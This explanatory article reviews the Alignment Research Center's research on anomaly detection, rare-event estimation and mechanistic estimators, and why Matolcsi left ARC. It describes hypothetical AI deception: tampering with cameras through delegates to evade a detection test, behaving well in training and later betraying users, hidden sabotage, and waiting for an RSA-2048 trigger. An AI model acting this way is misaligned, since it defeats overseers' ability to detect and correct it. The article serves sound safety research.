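The proposal also may not work when the AI delegates. If the AI builds a second AI to do the tampering, or hires people, then removing half of its own actions may just mean that the second AI is never built. The cameras then show a consistent picture, and the test doesn't detect the tampering. ARC's apparent answer was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would contain statements such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera", and removing that one should produce a contradiction. But this requires the explanation to cover how the hired people do their work, not just their goal. Matolcsi also couldn't tell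 what would happen with honest plans. The diamond stays on its pedestal partly because gravity is constant, and he had "no idea" whether deleting that fact from the explanation would make the predicted picture contradictory.

An honest AI can also fail the test. If a robber is trying to fake the pictures and the AI is defending both cameras, removing half of the AI's actions leaves one camera undefended. The two cameras' pictures then contradict each other, which makes the AI look guilty. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

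The other danger MAD was meant to catch was sudden betrayal, where the "usual reason" for a model's behaviour is hard to define. A model might behave well in training because good behaviour helps it gain power in the long run, and later turn on its users because that has become the better way to gain power. In a sense, it would have acted for the same reason both times. It may even have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage in training, in which case the supposedly clean examples would include some of the behaviour that the alarm should catch. The usual reason would have to be defined broadly to avoid bringing back the false alarms, but a broad definition could miss the betrayal.

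Matolcsi accepted that a suitable definition might exist, but never understood why ARC believed that one must. In a footnote, he said he was more worried that nobody really knew what any of the planned algorithms could look like. This makes his objections hard to assess. Each is a good reason to think that a simple version of MAD would fail, but there is no detailed version to test them against.

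### Where the problems stood in 2026

In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. He writes that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking, in which it gets a high score in a way they didn't intend. The idea sounds sensible in plain English, but nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", Winer writes, and he doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set it aside while they try to understand why models get a low loss.

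Winer is more hopeful about real data. Someone has to count how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice, because no one can deduce this from a network's weights. Counting seems to conflict with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer's rough answer is that the rule exists because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the world in that way, so ARC can learn about the inputs from samples as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. This seems safe for homework questions, but less obviously so when the inputs come from people who are trying to break the model.

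In Winer's simplest example, a model's inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown average. The ordinary way to estimate the model's average output is to run it on every sample and average the results. The alternative is to use the samples only to estimate the average input, then calculate the model's average output over the whole curve. Suppose the model just squares its input, the variance is 1 and the true average is 1, so the correct answer is 2. With 100 samples, the ordinary method has an expected squared error of 0.06. Estimating the average input, squaring it and adding 1 for the variance reduces the error to about 0.04. Both errors shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so the second method remains more accurate as samples are added.

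Inputs to a chatbot don't follow a bell curve, and ARC would need some initial assumptions about their distribution. Winer thinks that once ARC has those assumptions, the same approach can often beat sampling in more complicated cases. He calls the remaining questions bounded, but ARC has spent very little time thinking about them concretely.

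## Which problems turned out to be tractable?

Besides mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC wanted to use its explanations for low probability estimation (LPE), or estimating how often a model does something too rare to turn up in samples. Someone who runs a model 10,000 times will probably see no catastrophe whether the true rate is one in a million or one in a trillion, but those are very different risks for a model that will answer billions of questions. Unlike anomaly detection, LPE was defined precisely enough for ARC to run an experiment.

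### Rare words from small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. (This is Gabriel Wu, the former intern, not Wilson Wu, who is now on ARC's staff.) Each model had a vocabulary of about 48,000 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write. The researchers picked a target token and asked how often a model would rank it first when given random input of a particular kind. They used eight kinds of input, including hexadecimal strings, jumbled English words, jumbled Spanish, scraps of Python code, and capital letters after the words "He screamed" or "She screamed".

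The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to find the true frequencies. They chose 256 target tokens that came up between once in 100,000 runs and once in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would almost always find nothing. The measured frequencies were also rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

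Two of the four methods used importance sampling, in which the researcher draws inputs from a skewed distribution that makes the target more common, then corrects for the skew. If a word that normally occurs in one input in 1,000 occurs in one in ten of the skewed inputs, an input that contains it and produces the target counts for a hundredth as much. One method adjusted the odds of each input token separately, while the other changed inputs one token at a time and could account for how tokens interact.

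The method closest to ARC's ideas, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need an input that triggers the target. It records the numbers inside the network just before the model picks a token, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the two parts as independent, so any first part can be paired with any second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. The fourth method, a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

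Wu and Hilton graded the estimates with a formula that depends on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *q*:

loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

An estimate ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, so missing a danger counts as worse than raising a false alarm. On this measure, both kinds of importance sampling beat ARC's method, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token, which the researchers treated as equivalent to plain sampling. They held back four kinds of input until the methods were final, and the results on those were similar.

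The researchers remained interested in the losing approach because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which is sometimes impossible in practice. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that gives one particular result is infeasible, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. They also pointed out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is more or less adversarial training, the existing practice of searching for bad inputs and training on them. A method that doesn't need such inputs could offer something new.

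Matolcsi, whom the authors thank for contributing to the theory, called the paper "cool" but thought readers shouldn't forget that it was a negative result for ARC's methods. That is fair, though the method was a very simple version of the idea, which presumed independence once, at the end of the network, and used no information about how the earlier layers worked. A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), describes problems with both approaches. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and so estimates the probability as zero. ARC's method tends to overestimate rare events, because two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent.

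Matolcsi's main objection, in the third post of his sequence, was that LPE might be impossible at the scale ARC needed. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random words from an English dictionary and estimating the probability that it would respond with at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach those words in so many unlikely ways that he didn't see how anyone could add them up. ARC usually answered that it only had to know the probability "as well as the model does", but he had never managed to understand that standard.

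Matolcsi had more hope for using estimates of the chance of catastrophe only as a number to reduce in training, perhaps with much simpler tools. An attacker would look for input distributions on which the estimate was high, and the developers would train the model to lower it. But a scheming model might wait for a signal that no distribution was likely to include. Christiano's old example is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Those factors have almost no chance of appearing in any distribution that people can write down today, so training would hardly affect the model's plan to misbehave when it sees them. ARC acknowledges this problem, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

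### Sampling as the standard to beat

Neyman wrote in his post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that until 2025 ARC "had no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". The matching sampling principle (MSP) provided a benchmark.

Let *M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *c* is a question about the network and *x* is a random input. The principle says that every network architecture has an estimator *G*, and every choice of weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a fixed multiple of the network's own. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three conditions:

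- **Time.** It takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error.** Averaged over random questions, its squared error is no larger than that of the average of 1/ε² random runs: E<sub>*c*</sub>[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E<sub>*x*</sub>[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E<sub>*c*</sub>[Var<sub>*x*</sub>(*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*c*, *x*))]
- **Method.** It is mechanistic.

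Here E is the average and Var is the variance. If ε is 0.01, the estimator is allowed roughly the time of 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most a ten-thousandth of the variance of the network's output.

The condition on method is the informal one. The estimator may not assume that the outputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Winer's 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center gives an example where this restriction helps. Each whole number up to 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the problem is to estimate the average score.

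Sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an average that is off by about 0.03. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated, so it begins at 0. Checking 1,000 numbers can then move it by at most a millionth. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average should be only about 0.00003 from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer than the sample. If they don't, Winer admits, the estimate could be terrible, though by the no-coincidence principle there would then be a reason that someone could supply as advice.

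### Why only match it?

Using a network's structure can help enormously, as in Neyman's example of three unrelated one-in-a-million conditions. But the principle has to hold for every network, including those with little structure to use.

Neyman imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 about 49% of the time, when a rough argument gives 50%. It takes about 10,000 random inputs to notice the difference. One possible reason for it is that several gates share inputs. The explanation can include this fact, and the estimator then doesn't need to run the circuit. Another possible reason is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The explanation can identify the bits that matter, but the estimator still has to check the combinations.

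If an estimator has time to check only 512 inputs, it should check those and count the rest as half ones and half zeros. When the outputs are like coin tosses, its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random runs would give. This improvement is much smaller than the saving in the example of the three conditions. ARC therefore hopes to prove that an estimator never does worse than sampling, and expects such an estimator to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

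An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. A stronger version of the principle, which Neyman calls "train and explain", adds a second algorithm that monitors training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, taking at most a fixed multiple of the training time. Neyman thought this would be well worth doing to avoid a catastrophe, even if it doubled the cost of training.

### Slicing a ball

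The first problem ARC tackled under the new standard was a geometric one about how much of a ball is left after a series of random cuts. Each cut is a flat slice through the ball's original centre in a random direction, and everything on one side of it is thrown away.

In the formal version, each slice is defined by a random unit vector **v** in *n* dimensions, and a point **x** remains if its dot product with every **v** is at least zero. If we presume the slices are independent, each keeps half of what is left, so ten slices leave one part in 1,024. But slices overlap, and two whose vectors are 60 degrees apart leave a third of the ball, where independence would predict a quarter. The estimator has to correct for many such overlaps at once, in no more time than testing random points would take.

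ARC's algorithm starts with a function that equals 1 everywhere. For each slice in turn, it multiplies the current function by one that is 1 on the side to keep and 0 on the other, then replaces the product with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree. After the last slice, it calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly. In *n* dimensions, with the time needed for 1/ε² samples, the permitted degree *d* is the largest whole number for which *n<sup>d</sup>* is no more than 1/ε². For example, in 100 dimensions with the time needed for a million samples, the degree is 3, because 100³ is a million, and the polynomial has about 177,000 coefficients.

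The hard part was finding the best polynomial quickly. The obvious method takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which in this example is a trillion rather than a million. ARC reduced this time by writing the polynomials in terms of Hermite polynomials, a standard family that suits averages over random directions.

Neyman called the problem "somewhat toy" but thought ARC had learned a lot from it. The same approach worked for estimating how often a random logical formula is true and for estimating the permanent of a matrix of random 1s and −1s. ARC later published a more general treatment of such products of random quantities. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for slices whose directions follow an arbitrary bell curve or for slices chosen by a learning algorithm.

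### Random networks, layer by layer

ARC's most complete result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of all the outputs from the layer below and passes it through a simple function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gave the full proofs that ARC was still working out in 2025. Winer calls the paper's algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach.

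The task is to take a particular network with random weights and estimate its average output over bell-curve inputs, without running any inputs through it. The method is cumulant propagation, the same algorithm that in 2022 could give a square a negative average. Cumulants are statistics that describe how random quantities vary, separately and together. The cumulant κ(*X*) is the average of *X*, κ(*X*, *X*) is its variance, and κ(*X*, *Y*) is the covariance of *X* and *Y*, which is what remains of the average of their product once the separate averages are accounted for:

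average of *XY* = κ(*X*) κ(*Y*) + κ(*X*, *Y*)

The third-order cumulant κ(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) is likewise what remains of the average of *XYZ* after subtracting what the averages and covariances contribute. Higher orders follow the same pattern. Cumulants of third order and above are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

The algorithm starts with the exact value of every cumulant at the input layer. The inputs follow bell curves, and so do their weighted sums, which makes the first set of sums easy to handle. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero. A bell curve with average 0 and variance 1 comes out with an average of about 0.40, a variance of about 0.34 and a lopsided shape, which the third and higher cumulants describe. The algorithm approximates this step with Hermite polynomials, passes the new cumulants through the next set of weights,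 and repeats the process until it reaches the output. It tracks cumulants only up to some order *K* and leaves out nearly everything above that.

Ignoring the rest works because different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related. At a width of 256, the covariance between two of them is typically about 1/16. The formula for the next layer involves successive powers of this number, 1/256 and then 1/4,096, so the algorithm can stop early. But the covariance of a neuron with itself is about 1, so its powers don't shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore had to separately treat cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When they tested a version without this correction and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider. Their theoretical analysis had predicted this and led them to add the corrections.

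The researchers proved that, for any fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm matches sampling as the width grows. A faster version beats sampling by a factor equal to the width, provided the required error is small enough. The proofs cover networks with polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though the researchers think they could extend the proofs.

The experiments used ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, and about 17 billion random runs to establish the right answers. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. According to the theory, a wider network would restore the advantage, but the researchers don't know whether any mechanistic method can match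 sampling as the depth grows without limit, or in narrow networks.

The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's code spends most of its running time on a small fraction of those operations. ARC's researchers expect better code to fix this. They credit much of their approach to earlier work. In 2022, for example, Fischer and colleagues trained small models in a similar way, but worked mainly with averages and covariances.

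The result most relevant to safety came from replacing the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeds 3, which makes the average output the probability of a rare event. Using as much compute as about 5,700 random runs, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of roughly one in 570,000. Sampling with the same compute would do worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm continued to beat sampling and three other baselines until the events were nearly 100 times rarer.

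This is a much better result for ARC than the 2024 experiment, but it doesn't overturn that earlier result, because the 2024 language models had been trained on real text and code and these networks were untrained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a slightly larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply only before training changes the weights.

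### A contest for deeper networks

ARC sought help with the problem of depth by running a contest with AIcrowd, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. It began with random networks of eight hidden layers and offered at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. In its announcement, ARC said its methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it was very confident someone could improve them significantly. It described the contest as a starting point for handling trained networks, by working out how the estimates should change with each step of training. On the contest page, AIcrowd calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

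Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and as much help from language models as they liked. ARC wanted to see how far language models could get on a problem with a clear score, though it wasn't sure it would learn anything general from entries the models had mostly written. It also warned that contestants could easily cheat the program that counts their arithmetic operations.

By August the networks were much deeper. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry describes a first phase with 32-layer networks and $50,000 in prizes, out of more than $150,000 over two phases. In AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, the organisers promised to rescore every entry if complaints about the cost rules led to a major change, and offered $500 to $5,000 for useful community contributions.

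One entrant's paper, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations* (skibidi toilet, 2026), gives the scoring rule as the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used. The budget was 272 billion operations, enough for roughly 65,000 runs of the network at two operations per weight. Doubling the number of random samples halves the expected squared error but doubles the computation, so entrants can't improve their score by changing the number of samples and need a better method.

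The entry relies on a property of ReLU networks of this kind: doubling the input doubles the output. The average over all inputs therefore splits into a known constant, which accounts for their length, and an average over directions. The entrant estimates the average over directions by cubature, which averages a function over carefully chosen points. This seems closer to well-planned sampling than to cumulant propagation, since the chosen points stand for all the others. ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely. If entries like this one perform best at 32 layers, that would be some evidence against ARC's expectation, though it wouldn't rule out a better mechanistic method.

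### When the weights aren't random

The explanation π is empty in both solved problems because random slices and random weights have no learned structure to explain. ARC could therefore leave out the part of the principle that matters most for a real model. Neyman described a first serious attempt to include that part, on networks with one very wide hidden layer, random weights below it and trained weights above.

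Cumulant propagation isn't reliable here because training could produce upper weights that make the high-order cumulants large, and the algorithm drops those cumulants. ARC instead approximated the network with a high-degree polynomial and arranged its coefficients in tables. The cumulants of the output are then infinite sums of products of these tables. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the explanation can include all the tables the estimator needs, and ARC believed the tables could be learned during training.

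Adding up the sums was harder. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For layers that are only large, ARC was still looking for a quick way to recognise which terms are small enough to ignore. Neyman called the work substantial progress on "ultimately a fairly narrow setting". In May 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key open challenge. They suggested splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random part that their existing methods might handle.

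Neyman also thought it would be major progress to solve the problem for random recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time and use the same weights at every step. Reusing the weights makes interesting structure much more likely to arise by chance than in an ordinary random network.

### The 432-parameter problem

ARC has also studied trained networks small enough to analyze by hand. In January 2026 it released a collection of them, which *AlgZoo* describes. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while large language models have billions or more. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

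| Length of list | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | full |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less full |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | partial |

For ARC, explaining one of these networks means estimating its accuracy mechanistically. The 10-parameter network has to pick the second largest of two numbers, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is the smaller one. Its answer depends on the sign of *a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>, where *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> differ slightly for different combinations of inputs. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, it was enough to check which of *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> was larger. In the other two, *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The remaining difference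 makes the network wrong on about one input in 13,000. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy as closely.

ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is short enough, called surprise accounting. Each check with an unlikely result adds bits to a total. A result with a chance of one half adds one bit, and a match to one part in 2,048 adds 11. The whole explanation comes to about 40 bits. ARC considers this plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network, so it counts the explanation as a full understanding.

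Checking regions one by one quickly becomes infeasible, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in the weights, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for neurons with recognisable functions. One holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others combine these values to find the largest number when one particular entry is left out.

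ARC understood the idea well enough to build its own network from such parts, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But it could account for only about five of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and it had no good way to handle the errors in its approximations. ARC could describe some of what the network was doing but could not calculate how often the network would be right. It wrote that it would consider matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones, "a major research breakthrough", and it set the 432-parameter case as a public challenge.

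In August 2026, Christiano wrote in the comments under *Returning to ARC*, "We can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He can hardly have meant the 10-parameter network, which ARC has analyzed by hand. He was more likely talking about the collection as a whole, or about methods that would scale to larger models, since ARC regards that analysis as a warm-up.

The commenter who claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network reported an accuracy of 0.953019 calculated from the weights, and exactly the same figure from random sampling. This match is a reason for caution, because random sampling has some error and an independent calculation shouldn't be expected to agree with it perfectly. The match would make more sense if the commenter had sorted the sampled mistakes into categories and added them up again, which would describe the mistakes without predicting how many there are.

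Winer's best guess is that advice about a trained network should be a compressed description of it. A network with any strange property has a shorter description than a random one, and that description might be what the estimator needs. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned without human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. But running that short program would mean repeating the whole training process. Winer therefore suggests a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

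He calls many of these thoughts half-baked, and blames the lack of an example that ARC fully understands. He writes that a good toy example would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

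## Why did some researchers leave?

David Matolcsi seems to be the only former ARC staff member who has publicly explained why he left. He didn't think his work there was useful, because he thought ARC's plan would probably fail. He saw a decent chance that ARC would stumble on a good technique for studying neural networks along the way, but he thought there were better ways to spend his time.

Matolcsi found it harder to explain why leaving had taken him 15 months. While writing *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he imagined readers asking why he had kept working on something he considered doomed, and he felt intensely ashamed. He answered that question in a shorter post in 2025.

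### Staying a little longer

When he joined in October 2023, he already had most of the doubts he later published. He told himself to stay a little longer, because one of two good things would happen. Either his colleagues would convince him that the agenda was sound, or he would show them that it didn't work, and a group of smart people could do something else. He still thinks this was somewhat reasonable at first, but admits that it was largely motivated reasoning to justify what he already wanted to do.

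He had set no deadline, and the state of ARC's research made both outcomes unlikely. ARC had no definition of a heuristic explanation, so he couldn't refute the idea with a single counterexample, as he could a precise conjecture. An objection to one version always left room for another version. Christiano and Xu had no working example that could settle his doubts. After half a year, around April 2024, he was beginning to see that the discussions kept returning to the same arguments.

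Eight months in, two friends visited him in California and noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He was ashamed to talk about the work because he feared they would see how crazy it was. He now thinks he should have taken this as a warning and quit then, but he stayed another seven months, until January 2025.

Matolcsi blames this largely on cowardice. His attempts to get better at coding had failed, and he was afraid that if he quit, he wouldn't find anything else to do.

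It helped him out of this to spend his afternoons studying papers and serious blog posts from other branches of AI safety. After a few months he understood many of them much better. He also started to think about what he could do besides mathematics. When he eventually applied for jobs, the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute made him offers. He thought Redwood Research, ARC's neighbour in Berkeley, would probably have made him one too.

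He concludes that his fear was unfounded, which may be too hard on his earlier self. The offers came after months of reading, much of which he presumably did while ARC was paying him. They show that he could have started preparing sooner, but not that anyone would have hired him when his friends visited.

One commenter recognised the pattern and said that when they had strongly felt like quitting something but found reasons to stay a bit longer, staying had usually been a mistake. Commenters also discussed a large field experiment in which people who couldn't make up their minds flipped a coin. Those whose coin came up for a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later. Someone replied that nearly all of the effect came from people who had quit a job or ended a relationship, and that participants had rated their own happiness. Quitting a job is the relevant case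 here, so the experiment gives Matolcsi's advice a little support, but he left ARC to be more useful, and the experiment didn't measure usefulness.

### What he did instead

Matolcsi lists several other options that looked less promising than the three jobs but still better than staying. He could have become a grant-maker or a journalist, or put together a course on the kinds of safety research he liked. He also considered returning to Hungary to start a small organisation with friends who could code. They would have lived on Eastern European salaries and run a series of simple experiments, many of them repeats of famous old results.

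In a later post, Matolcsi gave three experiments by Ryan Greenblatt, a leading AI safety researcher, as examples of what he had in mind. Earlier language models were known to gain nothing from "filler" tokens, meaningless text that gives a model more room to compute before it answers. They also had trouble combining two facts without writing out the steps. Greenblatt found that recent models could do both. Matolcsi thought the experiments looked obvious in hindsight and that a capable beginner could have run them. Even a dull result would have shown that the old finding still held. At ARC, he had spent more than a year on questions without learning whether they had answers.

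He chose the AI Office expecting not to enjoy it, and saw the move as something of a personal sacrifice for an important cause. He now prefers the work to research, and compares it to a complex strategy board game in which good play brings new cards and the players help one another. He suspects that other researchers are also staying where they are because they wrongly expect different work to bore them. The post ends with a job advertisement for the AI Office, so he had some reason to make the work sound attractive.

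It is harder to say whether he is more useful there. One commenter was very pessimistic about EU institutions because all the leading models and, by the commenter's estimate, about 80% of the world's computing power were in the United States. Someone replied that the EU's rules apply to every developer that offers a frontier model on the EU market, which nearly all of them do.

### Three questions from friends

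To show what had bothered him at ARC, Matolcsi gives slightly stylised versions of real conversations with friends who knew nothing about its research. In each, the friend asks whether ARC's goal is simply impossible. In the first two, he replies with ideas he learned at ARC, until the friend asks what one of them means and he can't answer. In the third, he has no reply.

In the first conversation, about low probability estimation, a friend asks whether ARC really wants to calculate the chance that ChatGPT will say a particular word after 100 words of reasoning. A language model calculates probabilities only for the next token, so an exact answer would require adding up the probabilities of every sequence that leads to that word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible sequences of 100 tokens. Matolcsi would explain that ARC wanted to estimate the probability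 only "as well as the model knows".

It is unclear what that standard requires. It could refer to what the model would answer when asked, but the model may be unable to answer or may answer deceptively. If it instead covers anything someone could work out from the model's internal calculations, what counts depends on how much time they are willing to spend.

In the second conversation, the friend worries that mechanistic anomaly detection will raise a false alarm whenever anything unfamiliar happens. Matolcsi would describe ARC's idea of deleting some of the AI's planned actions to see whether the cameras' pictures then contradict each other. The friend asks what happens if the AI builds another robot to tamper with the cameras. Matolcsi would reply that ARC wanted to delete parts of the explanation instead, and to construct explanations that "carry over through delegated actions", but he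 couldn't say what this meant.

The last conversation starts with ARC's aim of explaining everything a model does. The friend asks what it means for an argument to explain a behaviour, and what the "type signature" of a heuristic argument is. In programming, a type signature states what kinds of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. The question is easy to answer for a formal proof, which is a list of statements that each follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and which a program can check. Matolcsi had no comparable answer for heuristic arguments.

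### Basics or finer details?

Matolcsi wrote that either ARC's direction was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the very basics. A commenter on his post repeated the sentence but changed "the very basics" to "the finer details". In his reply, Matolcsi treated the commenter as part of the group at ARC and referred to Xu as someone else, so the commenter was probably a colleague other than Xu.

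The colleague argued that the critique was already a few steps into the argument, and that their discussions at ARC, including some that January, had gone further. The colleague took no position on whether the objections were fatal, but thought nobody could tell without examining the details closely.

Matolcsi disagreed, because his friends usually got to one of the three questions within minutes. He thought the agenda would collapse after five minutes of an outsider's questions if Christiano and Xu, and perhaps others, did not have convincing-sounding answers. He therefore considered those answers part of the basics, and he had never understood them.

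The two of them may have been talking about different things, since a question can be basic even when its answer is long and technical. A child can ask why an aeroplane stays up, and a good answer takes some physics. But the child can see the aeroplane fly, and so has good reason to believe an answer exists. ARC had nothing like that to show Matolcsi, so he could only judge the answers themselves.

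His evidence has a weakness too. It comes from only a few conversations, because he usually avoided explaining ARC's work to outsiders, and in those he was defending a plan he didn't believe in. Someone who did believe in it might have been able to defend it for longer than a few minutes. On the other hand, he had spent most of his time at ARC putting the same questions to the two people best able to answer them, so if he couldn't pass on their answers, that was probably not entirely his fault.

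### Unsound, or misunderstood?

Matolcsi expected that Xu might reply to his post with answers that sounded fairly convincing, and that he would only be able to ramble in return. This had already happened under another of his posts, where he thanked Xu for the reply and apologised for still not understanding it. He could not tell whether he was bad at following sound arguments or was listening to the "elaborate self-delusions" of people smarter and better at arguing than he was. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", meaning that he had stopped trusting his ability to judge such arguments.

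ARC's leaders may have had strong intuitions about something that nobody had yet defined. This explanation fits the evidence better than either of Matolcsi's two. He comes close to it when he says he can't follow the arguments because he doesn't understand how his colleagues imagine heuristic arguments. If the answers relied on a mental picture that Christiano and Xu shared, they could have sounded right in conversation and stopped making sense when he tried to reconstruct them alone.

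Later writing by ARC's researchers supports this reading, though more strongly on some questions than on others. Winer admitted in 2026 that he couldn't begin to explain how anomaly detection would work, which shows that Matolcsi was not the only one confused about it.

ARC has made some progress on the other two questions. Its researchers now treat an explanation as advice to an estimator, which gives explanations something like a type signature. They still don't know what that advice would contain for a large trained network.

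The matching sampling principle also replaces "as well as the model knows" with a standard that people can check. But matching random sampling is easy for a single very rare event. If the event happens once in a billion runs of the model, and the estimator may use as much time as 10,000 runs, an estimator that always answers "zero" has a small enough error to pass. So the principle alone doesn't settle how well anyone should be able to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

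Matolcsi probably had good reason to be confused, at least about anomaly detection. This weakens the idea that he had merely missed something his colleagues could have written down, though it doesn't make the agenda unsound, because research often starts from an intuition that people can't yet put into words. It also makes his decision to leave easier to defend than his decision to stay. As he points out, working there wasn't productive for him under either explanation, so he didn't need to know which was right.

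### Those who stayed, and others who left

Matolcsi calls himself a coward for staying but says that this doesn't apply to the people who continued to work at ARC. Some of them rate its chances more highly than he does. Others work on narrower questions, where he thinks it can be reasonable to defer to colleagues about the overall plan.

Deferring was harder for him because he worked on the overall plan. Deference also affects how much an outsider should infer from others staying. When he was there, Christiano and Xu did most of the thinking about the overall plan. A colleague who trusted them and worked on estimating the output of random networks was contributing expertise, but not an independent opinion on whether the whole plan would work.

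Many people come to ARC only for a limited time, so their leaving isn't a resignation. Gabriel Wu, who worked on the experiments with rare words, came as an intern. The physicist who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* went home after two weeks, having had a lot of fun with the problems and hoping to keep puzzling over them.

Much less is public about the other researchers missing from the Alignment Research Center's September 2026 staff list. Neither Xu nor Neyman seems to have announced a departure or given a reason for one. The list covers only full-time researchers, so a missing name doesn't prove that someone has left.

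George Robinson has left ARC. According to MATS's *George Robinson*, he was a doctoral student in algebraic number theory at Oxford and is now an independent researcher in London and a member of the London Initiative for Safe AI. He gives no reason for leaving, but he hasn't abandoned ARC's ideas. He wants to lead a research effort in London on a systematic, theoretically grounded approach to understanding neural networks.

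Robinson also supervises newcomers through MATS, on projects that resemble ARC's work. Most involve finding mechanistic ways to estimate quantities that people usually estimate by random sampling, or developing heuristic explanations for mathematical statements. Newcomers who prefer more abstract work can study the general theory of heuristic arguments, including versions of the no-coincidence principle. ARC had made this theory a lower priority by the time Matolcsi left.

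## Why did others stay, or come back?

Christiano returned to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in August 2026 after working in government. On his homepage, he lists earlier jobs as technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He doesn't explain there, or in *Returning to ARC*, why he took those jobs. A post on ARC's blog from before his return credits him as a collaborator, so he hadn't lost touch with the research.

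He is much clearer about why he came back. He had many other options, but thought people in AI safety undervalued ARC's kind of work. He planned to make ARC his main focus for six months and to keep advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at CAISI. In September the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company OpenAI, also appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across the company.

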